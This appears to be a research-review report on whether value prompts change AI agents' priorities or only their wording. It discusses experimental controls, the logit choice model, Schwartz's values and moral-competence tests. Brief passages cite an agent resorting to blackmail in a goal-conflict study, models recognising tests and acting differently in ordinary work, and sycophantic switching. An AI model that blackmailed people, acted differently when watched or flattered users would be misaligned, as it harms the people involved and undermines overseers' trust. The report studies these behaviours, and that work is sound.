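# Value prompts in AI agents: changed priorities, imitated values and task ability

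## What a value prompt is and what the question asks

A value prompt is a passage in an AI agent's instructions that describes what the agent values, such as animal welfare, thrift or novelty, without prescribing what it should do in a particular case. A company can write one to shape decisions that it cannot foresee. The agent's choices may then shift towards the value, or the agent may adopt the value's vocabulary and still make the same choices. Either way, it may become better or worse at its work. The question is therefore both whether a value prompt changes the agent's priorities and whether the agent can still do its work well.

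### Language models, system prompts and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. During pre-training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the network is good at predicting how books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions continue. To continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", the network needs a method of multiplication, and to continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs some model of what each rival believes and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to simulate in this way personas.

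A pre-trained language model will continue any text. To turn it into an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's turns. In post-training, they adjust the model's weights to make helpful and accurate turns more likely and harmful ones less likely. This gives the model a default persona, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think post-training mainly refines this one character among the many the model can produce, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

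The system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, and it can give the model a different persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and put the same 240 questions to three openly available models with each prompt. The models took on a wide range of these characters, and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. The models were asked for their views, for instance on people who take credit for others' work. The experiment therefore tested how personas change a model's answers, and it included no practical tasks such as buying or building something.

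An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools. The software carries out the actions that the model's output specifies, feeds the results back to the model as text, and repeats this until the task is finished. For example, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gave models four tools, which let them search for experiences at a holiday destination, read the details, check availability and buy tickets. The model makes a purchase by writing text in a format that the booking software can execute. So the same network produces an agent's explanations and its actions by the same process, and no mechanism forces them to agree.

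### The catering case

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order lunch for a staff meeting. The agent can search for caterers, compare menus, check delivery times and place the order, and it writes a short memo about its choice. The manager's request does not mention animals, but the company that runs the agent has added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the agent cares about them.

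Without that sentence, the agent might order a platter of cold meats. This order reflects the model's default values, the priorities it shows without a value prompt. With the sentence, the agent may order the same platter but write a memo about respect for living creatures. Or it may choose a menu with less meat, perhaps with a memo only about delivery times. It is also possible that both the memo and the order change, or that neither does.

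An agent's orientation is the relative weight its choices give to different considerations, here price, taste, punctuality and the treatment of animals. If the sentence leads the agent to choose a different menu because animals now count for more, its orientation has changed. If the agent uses language typical of someone who holds the value but makes the same choices as before, it is imitating the value. Imitation in this sense does not imply an intent to deceive. A network that has learned from human writing how animal lovers express themselves can reproduce that style whenever the context calls for it.

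Capability, or ability, is how well an agent can do a task when it is fully directed at it. In the catering case, this includes finding a firm that delivers on time, adding up the prices correctly and respecting a nut allergy. An agent may not fully use an ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, tests this in models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. It infers what each model can do from its performance on subtasks, then compares this with what the model does when the same subtasks are part of a larger job. Most models fell short of their demonstrated ability in some tasks, especially in gathering information. If the agent with the value prompt compares only two caterers where it used to compare ten, it may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill and not be using it.

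In this report, an agent cares about something if it tends to give it weight in its choices, even when that means giving up some other benefit and nobody has mentioned it. This definition does not imply that the agent feels anything. If a meatless menu is also the cheapest and tastiest, an agent could choose it without any concern for animals. If the manager asks for the kindest menu, an agent that picks it shows only that it knows which menu is kindest.

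*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) builds a game around the cost condition. Language models drive tractors to harvest corn, and when an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it with no penalty or swerve, which usually uses two units of fuel. The instructions don't list animals among the things that count towards the score. Hitting a rock takes ten units and damages the tractor, so the rocks test ability, because a model that avoids them has understood the controls and the penalties. All nine models avoided practically every rock. One version of the instructions includes "your morality" among the scored criteria without defining it. This is close to a value prompt, although it also attaches a score to the value. Under this version, five of the six models that reason before they answer killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without the reference to morality,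 all six killed more than 84%.

The models in the first condition gave something up for a consideration that nobody had named, which meets most of the functional definition. It is less clear what that consideration was. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and Brazilek and colleagues infer that protecting the farmer's property explains the swerving better than compassion does. Similarly, a new order in the catering case might reflect concern for animals or for the company's reputation among its vegetarian staff.

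### Value prompts, direct orders and retraining

A value prompt gives an agent a value and leaves it to work out what that value implies in each case. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) defines a value statement as general guidance for the decisions that a task and its scoring leave open. A direct order such as "Buy the vegetarian menu" settles the choice, so an agent that obeys it shows only that it can follow instructions. The order also gives no guidance when the same agent has to choose gifts for the speakers and one option is a leather folder.

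The boundary between a value prompt and an order is gradual. An early version of the travel experiment included the instruction "Consider the welfare of all sentient beings when making your selections", which doesn't specify a booking but directs the agent's attention when it chooses. Brazilek and colleagues replaced it with a company identity, in which the agent works for Lithos Journeys, a travel firm that favours trips that are good for the people, animals and places they affect. In one of their value statements, Liang and colleagues asked programming agents to "prefer the bold transformation" over the safe small change. This applies to any programming task, but it is close to an order because it specifies the kind of action to take.

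The Lithos identity was enough to change what the agents bought. Users in this experiment asked enthusiastically for, say, an authentic spectacle in Seville, and the best match was always an option that exploits animals, such as a bullfight. Under a neutral company identity, none of the ten models chose harmless options more often than the 65% expected from random picking. Under the Lithos identity, the share of harmless outcomes rose in every model, by between 17 and 77 percentage points. Scoring was based only on the ticket bought, so nothing the agent wrote about animals could raise the figure. A refusal to buy also counted as harmless. Brazilek and colleagues add that the gain may partly reflect a general skill at following system prompts. That caveat applies to every value prompt, because an agent has to read and apply the prompt to act on it.

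The value may also belong to someone other than the agent. If the office manager writes that the staff care about animals, a competent agent would order a meatless lunch to serve the customer well, even if it had no priorities of its own about animals. So an experiment on users' values measures something different from an experiment on a value that the system prompt assigns to the agent, and neither measures the model's default values.

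Developers can also train values into a model's weights. In constitutional AI, they use a written list of principles during training, and the result persists in every later conversation. A value prompt does not change the weights, so it affects the model only when it is in the input. Other text in the input can also weaken its effect. When Brazilek and colleagues added four lines about the mechanics of driving to the harvest game's instructions, after the passage on morality, the share of animals killed rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect, so the content of the four lines must have mattered.

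### Schwartz's theory of basic human values

Many experiments on value prompts take their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions or objects. He derives ten basic values from three requirements of human existence: the needs of individuals as organisms, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. Nine of the ten fall into four higher-order types, which form two opposing pairs.

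| Higher-order type | Basic values and their goals | Opposite type |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of acts that upset others or break norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status and control) | Self-transcendence |
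| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, aims at pleasure and belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges all ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who seeks novelty will tend to undermine old customs. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. People differ widely in which values they rank highest, but the pattern of conflict and compatibility stays much the same.

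Schwartz's (2022) account of how values lead to action is close to the idea of orientation. Almost any act serves some values at the expense of others, and he holds that the trade-off among these values guides what people do. Someone can pursue opposed values on different occasions, though not in a single act. He also defines human values as inseparable from emotion, whereas the functional sense of caring leaves emotion out.

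Liang and colleagues give two reasons for using the theory with agents. Its values apply to any task, and each higher-order type has an opposite to test it against. If openness and conservation change an agent's work in different ways, the presence of a value statement alone cannot explain the difference. Some everyday value prompts are harder to place in the theory. A love of novelty is clearly stimulation. Concern for animals probably belongs under universalism, whose definition includes nature but doesn't mention animals, and thrift has no obvious place among the ten values.

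The theory also comes with questionnaires, which make it easy to collect self-reports, a model's own descriptions of its values. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince gave the small model GPT-4o-Mini a persona and a reversed persona for each of the ten values, and had it fill in a 57-item questionnaire 300 times per persona. Compared with a neutral persona, the answers moved in the expected direction for every value, and personas for neighbouring values produced similar profiles. Hyland and colleagues interpret this as simulation under instruction and leave open whether it would carry over to an agent's decisions. An enacted value, the priority that an observer can infer from the options an agent picks, needs a different kind of test, because a model that knows how a traditionalist would answer a questionnaire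 can score high on tradition without having turned anything down for its sake.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a well-known philosophical statement of the idea that goals and ability can vary separately. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so that in principle an agent could pursue almost any goal, however intelligent it is. He pictures the two as perpendicular axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant planner could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for a few weak constraints. For example, a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complex motivations, and a set of motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with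 an agent's decision processes before the agent can be said to have them.

The thesis concerns which agents could exist. It does not imply that a given way of changing an existing agent will affect its values without affecting its ability. An agent that orders lunch as skilfully as before and gives more weight to animals may well be possible, but a sentence in the system prompt may fail to produce it, or may produce an agent that gives animals more weight but also checks fewer delivery times. Bostrom notes that even if a combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, it may not be easy in practice to give a system the goal one has chosen. A sentence that shapes the memo but never affects the order also fails to meet his condition of functional integration. Finally, the thesis is about final goals, whereas a value prompt usually adds one consideration to a task that the agent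 still has to complete.

Language models give a further reason for doubt, because the same training produces both their knowledge and their values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that training favours answers that are both factually correct and normatively good, and concludes that the orthogonality of knowledge and values does not apply to these models. This goes too far as a reply to Bostrom, whose claim is about what is possible rather than what training tends to produce. The argument is stronger against the assumption that a prompt can change a model's values without changing anything else.

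*Value Entanglement* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such a connection. It compares models' internal activity when they process virtuous and harmful actions, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and expensive and cheap objects. From each contrast it computes a direction in the network's activity that represents moral, grammatical or economic value. In many of the models, though not all, the three directions overlapped more than they should if the model kept these kinds of value separate. A prompt that makes moral considerations more prominent in such a model could also affect how it judges a caterer's prices. The experiments did not test this on agents with value prompts, so we would have to measure the agent itself to learn whether this happens and whether the effect is large enough to spoil a lunch order.

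## How to tell a changed priority from imitation

When a company adds a sentence about animals to its catering agent's instructions, three things could change. The wording hypothesis is that only the agent's language changes. Its memos mention animals, but its orders stay the same. The priority hypothesis is that the agent gives animals more weight in its choices. The ability hypothesis is that the agent becomes worse, or possibly better, at ordering lunch. More than one of these can be true. For example, the agent might pay extra for a humane menu and also overlook a nut allergy that it would have noticed before.

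| Hypothesis | Text | Choices | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | More talk of animals | The same menus at the same prices | As before |
| Priority | May or may not mention animals | Humane menus more often, even at some extra cost | As before |
| Ability (if it falls) | No particular change | More erratic, with no consistent direction | More menus that are worse on every count, more wrong totals |

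The memo is the weakest evidence because a memo full of concern for animals fits the wording and priority hypotheses equally well, and a memo that doesn't mention animals doesn't rule out a changed priority. The test therefore has to rely on the agent's choices and errors.

### A model of the choice

Suppose the agent has to choose between a standard menu and a humane one, which involves less animal suffering. The two are equally tasty and punctual, but the humane menu costs more. Economists often describe such choices with a logit model, which turns the balance of considerations into a probability:

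P(humane) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − g)))

Here g is the extra price of the humane menu, and w is the weight the agent gives to animals, in the same units. When g equals w, the agent is equally likely to order either menu, so w is also its indifference price. Each additional unit of surcharge divides the odds of a humane order by about 2.7.

The numbers in the following table are invented. The bottom row describes an agent that puts the same weight on animals as before but has become less sensitive to differences between menus. To model this, we multiply (w − g) by 0.25.

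| Probability of the humane menu | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the value prompt, w = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Priority changed, w = 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Ability reduced, w = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

If the value prompt raises w from 0.5 to 2.0, the chance of a humane order at a surcharge of 1 rises from 0.38 to 0.73, and the indifference price moves from 0.5 to 2.0. If the agent only imitates the value, its memo changes but its choices still match the top row.

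The bottom row shows why an experiment needs to test more than one price. At a surcharge of 3, the muddled agent orders the humane menu more often than the agent that has gained concern for animals, but only because its choices have become more random. If an experiment offered only expensive humane menus, this randomness would look like concern for animals. The difference is clear at equal prices, where the muddled agent orders the humane menu less often than before.

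A more direct test of ability adds a third menu that costs more than the standard one, arrives later, tastes worse and contains just as much meat. This menu can't be the best choice, however the agent weighs price, punctuality, taste and animals, so an agent that keeps ordering it is making mistakes. An experimenter can then test the subtasks separately, as in the 2025 work on goal-directedness, to find out whether the agent has lost a skill or stopped using it.

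The model simplifies by assuming that the agent trades concern for animals against money at a steady rate. An agent that applied the value as a strict rule would order the humane menu at any price. Also, w includes every reason to prefer the humane menu apart from its price, so if that menu also looks healthier, w rises for a reason unrelated to animals.

### Controls and the explanations they remove

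Even a clear shift in the curve may have a cause other than the value. For example, any added text might have produced it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which calling an agent "the AI system" instead of using its name had a larger effect on whether it resorted to blackmail than removing the conflict over its goals. A placebo prompt checks for effects like this. It has about the same length and form as the value prompt but unrelated content, such as a sentence saying that the agent loves railway history. If the railway sentence changes the lunch orders as much as the animal sentence does, concern for animals is not the explanation.

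The placebo can't rule out that merely mentioning animals made the agent attend to them, regardless of the importance the prompt gave them. To test this, an experimenter needs a prompt with the opposite value, such as one stating that the agent regards animals purely as a resource. If both prompts increase humane orders relative to the placebo, the topic is responsible, but if one increases them and the other reduces them, the content of the value is responsible. Liang and colleagues used both kinds of control with their coding agents. The comparison only works if humane orders can both rise and fall. An agent that almost never buys the humane menu under the placebo can hardly buy it less, so the experimenter should set a surcharge at which the agent buys each menu fairly often.

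The effect may also depend on the exact words. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The experiment tested language models' default values, without a value prompt. Changing the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preference. The original scenarios had also distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the labels, so a bias toward one label could look like a moral preference. With balanced scenarios, some models chose at random on several of the characteristics. The models are now old, but the catering case has the same problem if the humane menu always comes first in the list, because a preference for first items will look like concern for animals.

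Newer models have similar problems. Libert and colleagues put nine of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, into three simulated jobs. An agent at an industrial plant detects a chemical leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for legal review before intervening. A support agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. An agent at a financial firm can answer a question about data policy or only send a link. The instructions don't tell the agent to hold any particular value, so the experiment measures how its default priorities affect its choices when it also has an operator's instructions to follow. Each job had five levels of stakes, and each level was worded five ways with the same facts and figures. Each model faced every combination 100 times.

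For eight of the nine models, a paraphrase alone could change how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest difference was 99 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 repetitions, the standard error from chance is at most 5 points. Running the same prompt thousands of times would give a precise estimate for that wording but little information about any other. An experiment on a value prompt should therefore vary the wording of both the prompt and the task, and check whether the average shift is large compared with the spread between wordings.

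It should also use the same sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. When Libert and colleagues tested an insider-trading scenario on an earlier set of models, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53% at temperature 0.6.

These results also raise a doubt about w. Libert and colleagues describe two interpretations that fit their data. A model may have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, in which case averaging over many wordings would recover it. Or the model may have no such policy, only responses that depend on the wording. Under the second interpretation, w is only an average over the wordings an experimenter happened to choose. That average could still predict an agent's orders if the wordings resemble those in real use, but calling it the agent's priority would be hard to justify. Libert and colleagues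 also suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents of this kind. Three scripted jobs are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, especially as several models were almost perfectly consistent in one of them, the chemical leak, where Llama 3.3 got the highest possible score.

Raising the sacrifice a value requires in steps shows whether the agent gives the value a weight or follows it only when no sacrifice is needed. The support job illustrates this with the price of an upgrade, although the customer would pay it, not the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost next to nothing, but in only 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly reacted to the price. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price, which is hard to reconcile with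 a steady weighting.

To detect such reversals, Libert and colleagues divide the net change between the two ends of the scale by the total movement along the way, and correct for chance. For example, if an agent ordered the humane menu in 80%, 60%, 70%, 40% and 20% of runs as the price rose, the net change would be 60 points and the total movement 80, which gives 0.75 before the correction. A steady decline would give 1. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9, so the models responded much more steadily to rising stakes than to paraphrase.

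Scoring can introduce its own bias. A scorer who knows that an agent was given the animal sentence may interpret an ambiguous order as kind. If the outcome is a purchase, a program can record it without reading the memo, as in the travel experiment by Brazilek and colleagues. If the outcome is a plan or a report, the scorer should not see the prompt, and should ideally get a version without the value's typical vocabulary. Many researchers use another language model as the scorer. According to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), this creates an "acute bootstrapping problem" in tests of moral competence, presumably because the scorer needs the same skill that the test is meant to establish. The proposed alternative is to check whether a model identifies the same moral features when a case changes in ways that shouldn't matter. This check doesn't require anyone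 to decide which answer is right.

A task that names the value gives away part of the answer. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for relying on ready-made scenarios that explicitly highlight their moral features. If one menu is labelled "cruelty-free", the agent only has to match the label to its prompt. In a better test, the menus list eggs, ham and the names of the farms, and the agent has to work out which menu is worse for animals. An agent may fail this harder test because it doesn't notice the relevant facts rather than because it gives them no weight. To tell these apart, the experimenter can ask the same model in a fresh conversation which menu causes more suffering. If the model answers correctly there but ignores the difference when it orders, it failed because it gave the facts no weight.

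Finally, a model may recognise the situation as a test. Moral dilemmas and their approved answers are common in training data, and two menus that differ only in how the chickens lived look like an exam question. A model could then give the answer that suits a test and behave differently in ordinary work. Experimenters can address this by hiding the choice in a routine errand, with a dozen caterers, a tight deadline and many differences unrelated to animals. But each added difference makes it harder to attribute the order to any one of them, so experimenters need both the two-menu test and the errand. If the value prompt shifts the orders only in the two-menu test, the agent may be responding to the test.

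### Obeying an instruction and having a priority

An experiment can pass all these controls without showing what the agent gives weight to. If the system prompt says that the agent cares about animals and the agent orders an available humane menu, it may do so because it now gives weight to animals, or because it gives weight to the wishes of the company that wrote the prompt. As long as the humane menu is good for the animals and also pleases the company, the two weights add up, and only their sum can be inferred from the orders. In the invented example, the prompt raised w by 1.5, and the curve would look the same whichever weight had grown.

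To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenter needs a menu that is good for animals but doesn't please the company. Suppose a caterer without a welfare label uses eggs from well-kept hens. The agent can learn how the hens are kept from the farm's records, but nobody at the company will ever know. If the extra 1.5 went to animals, the agent should still order this menu with a probability of 0.73 at a surcharge of 1. If it went to pleasing the company, the probability should fall back to 0.38.

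An agent that serves what the company really wants, and not just what the company notices, would also pass this test by buying the unlabelled eggs. A better test for such an agent is to release it from the value by telling it that either menu is fine for this order. Obedience then no longer gives it a reason to pay the surcharge, but concern for animals still does. The message has to leave both menus open, because an agent that gives weight to animals might still comply if told to order the standard menu.

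Libert and colleagues included a similar test for default priorities, adding information that settled the dilemma, so that everyone affected preferred the same option and the responsible authority allowed it. In the data-policy job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did not choose that option. When the dilemma was open, it had answered the customer's question directly at every level of sensitivity, and it sometimes kept doing so even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. GPT-5.4 always chose the agreed option in this job, although its choices were erratic when the dilemma was open. So whether a model defers when it should does not show whether it has a stable priority of its own.

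This complicates the test for lost ability. Claude's insistence was scored as an error because it chose an option that was worse for everyone, but the cause was a firm preference, not confusion. Mistral, GLM and Llama also chose such options in the same job, but randomness was the more likely cause, because their choices had been close to a coin flip from the start. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these causes. An agent has probably given animals too much weight if its mistakes all favour them, but if it also buys late, overpriced platters of cold meat, it is getting worse at the job.

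### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026), a *Nature* paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, discusses a broader version of this question. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, it distinguishes moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate output, from moral competence, which means producing it on the basis of morally relevant considerations. We routinely infer competence from performance in people, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) describes why this inference is unsafe for language models. A good answer may come from reasoning about the problem or from reproducing patterns in the training data, and it is difficult to tell which. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile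 problem.

Their paper is about the moral judgement of models in general, but a value prompt makes the problem worse because it indicates which patterns to reproduce. The problem also goes beyond the kind of imitation in which an agent's memo changes and its orders don't. An agent might reliably order the humane menu because animal lovers in its training data do, without processing anything about the animals. Its choices would then be right for as long as the cases resembled familiar ones.

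Haas and colleagues therefore recommend trying to disconfirm competence, using cases in which imitation would give a different answer from real moral reasoning. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one of their examples, in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. Genetically, the child would be the son's half-sibling. The case resembles incest but has different ethical implications, and it is unlikely to occur in the training data. A model that condemns it as incest is probably matching patterns. Stanford's course page *Moral evaluations* illustrates the idea with two chess positions that differ only in the placement of one pawn but have opposite tactical meanings. For the catering agent, a mushroom dish called "hunter's feast" would be a similar test.

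The roadmap also calls for varying each case in ways that should matter morally and ways that should not. One example, according to UAB Reporter, is lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, whether it is Monday or Tuesday. A competent model should change its answer because of the party but not because of the day. Its answer should also stay the same when the question's format changes. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words.

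Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned the proposal into a test of arguments. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, again without a value prompt. A judge model identified the type of argument in each answer, such as an argument from consequences, and posed the standard critical questions for that type. The test assumes that a facsimile should fail when questioned on its individual steps. The models' defences scored well above the minimum on every criterion. But the answers to critical questions are also text, and a model that has learned how people argue may also have learned how they defend their arguments. So the test is better at catching incoherent reasoning than at ruling out imitation. Henselmans and colleagues also point out that a model may have good reasons to change its position under questioning, so a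 changed answer isn't automatically evidence of a facsimile.

### Objections to the standard

Students on the Stanford course asked whether we could prove moral competence in humans if we held them to the same standard. The question is fair, since people also repeat moral phrases they have picked up from others. But part of the standard is quite modest. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typos and similar small changes shifted language models' survey answers, although people are known to be robust to such changes. Adversarial cases like the sperm donation are more demanding, and a fair comparison would test people on them too.

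Another objection is that the pessimistic findings come from poor tests. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a benchmark of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. GPT-5.4's open-ended answers scored 68% against these lists. When asked to write such a list itself, as the philosophers had, the model captured 88% of their content. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, went from 54% to 86%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the open-ended format understated what the models could do. In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar writes that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

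In studies of value prompts, an agent whose memo omits animals may still know that they matter, so the omission alone doesn't show ignorance. But showing that a model can list every relevant consideration doesn't solve the facsimile problem, because the model could use the same knowledge to act on a value or to imitate one. Zhu and Lazar distinguish between identifying considerations and weighing them, and their evidence is stronger for identifying them.

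Freire and colleagues object that even the term "moral competence" may be too generous. If moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it, whatever their test results. The functional definition of caring avoids this dispute because it refers only to what an agent tends to do.

Another of the Stanford students asked when a sufficiently convincing simulation of moral reasoning becomes competence. On the functional definition, an agent that gave animals the same weight in every wording, at every price and in unfamiliar cases would care about them, even if it had learned to do so by copying patterns. But a company can only test a sample of those cases, and an imitation is most likely to fail in the ones the company didn't think to include.

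## From stated values to choices

Asking an agent for its opinions is the quickest way to check whether a value prompt has worked. But opinions shift easily, and a shift is consistent with all three hypotheses from the previous section: that the prompt changes only the agent's wording, that it changes the agent's priorities, or that it changes the agent's ability.

### Political opinions under a moral prompt

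In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models answers to a moral questionnaire and told each model that these answers described its own moral orientation. In one condition the answers endorsed a value, such as care or respect for authority, and in the other they rejected it. Each model then responded to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

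This value prompt had a large effect. Endorsing care rather than rejecting it moved the models an average of 5.8 points to the left and 3.7 points in the libertarian direction. Endorsing authority moved them 6.8 points in the authoritarian direction.

Yuan and colleagues also presented the moral answers as another person's and asked the model to predict that person's politics. In another version, the model played a political strategist picking the response most likely to appeal to a voter with those morals. The table shows the average distance between a model's positions under endorsement and rejection.

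| Moral value | The model's own | Another person's | A voter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 7.9 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Fairness | 8.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Loyalty | 6.2 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Authority | 7.6 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Purity | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Utilitarianism | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Deontology | 3.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

A strategist has to know which opinions go with a value but doesn't have to share it. This knowledge was enough to produce the largest shifts, so the smaller shift in the models' own opinions could have happened without a change in their priorities. Yuan and colleagues suggest that speaking about someone else loosens constraints on a model. If they are right, the models' default values still had some influence when the prompt described the new morality as their own.

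A real change of priorities would also have changed the opinions, so the result doesn't count against the priority hypothesis. The result also doesn't measure ability, because the propositions have no correct answers and a model whose judgement had worsened would not have lost points.

### Personas in self-reports and in behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared what models say about themselves with what they do. Its prompts gave models personas based on personality traits, not values, so its evidence on value prompts is indirect. One persona was agreeable and the other was high in self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled in two questionnaires with and without a persona. The questionnaires measure self-regulation and the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness,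 extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Each persona also had a behavioural task. To test the agreeable persona, Han and colleagues asked the model to resolve a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a contrary opinion from the user. They counted a switch to the user's side as sycophancy. To test the self-regulated persona, they used a card game in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards bring a reward and bad cards a penalty, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.

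The analysis used logistic regression to predict from a score whether the model had a persona. A rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of a persona by exp(β), where β is the score's coefficient. For self-reported agreeableness, β was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the style of the persona prompt, which multiplies the odds by 37 to 81. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 0.95 to 1.38. The self-regulated persona was similarly easy to detect from self-reported self-regulation, with a β of 2.2 to 2.9, but risk-taking in the card game did not reliably predict it. In the catering case, an auditor could tell from the agent's description of itself whether its instructions contained the animal sentence, but she would have to guess if she saw only the lunch orders.

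This is what the wording hypothesis predicts, but the conclusion depends on whether the tasks measure the traits. Agreeable people tend to conform, but a friendly character can keep to its view of a moral dilemma without being inconsistent. A self-controlled player might calculate that the best number of cards is high. The personas may therefore have had little effect on behaviour because they didn't call for any particular behaviour in these tasks. A sentence about animals is much more closely linked to a choice of menus.

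Han and colleagues found a similar gap in the models' default traits. When the models had no trait persona, only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

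### Schwartz's values in everyday dilemmas

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tied the choices more closely to the values. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice and had two language models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values in response to each post. They then arranged the actions into a dataset of 15,000 questions, VALACT-15K, in which each question offers four actions representing different values. In one post, a parent complains that the child's father plans to take their three-year-old son to his new partner's house, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options include insisting on a say in all future plans, proposing a meeting about the agreement, and reminding the father of the family's traditions.

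The first experiment measured default values. Ten models filled in a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory and then chose the most appropriate action in each question. Each of the ten values got a self-reported score from the questionnaire and an enacted score, which was the share of choices that went to it. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. It was 0.41 for 47 people who completed the questionnaire and a sample of the questions. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap" that models share with humans.

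The correlation of 0.32 is imprecise because it is calculated across only ten values. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, and averaging over ten models hardly narrows it because the models made almost the same choices. Any two models' enacted values correlated at 0.99 or higher. The models' average also correlated at 0.99 with the human participants' average, even though individual people differed widely from each other.

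This agreement suggests another explanation for the gap. The instructions were to choose the most appropriate action, and some values may lead to better advice than others. Advice to lecture a former partner about family traditions is awkward, even for someone who cares about tradition. If the choices depend on the quality of the options, they reveal less about anyone's priorities, and a weak correlation with the questionnaire is unsurprising.

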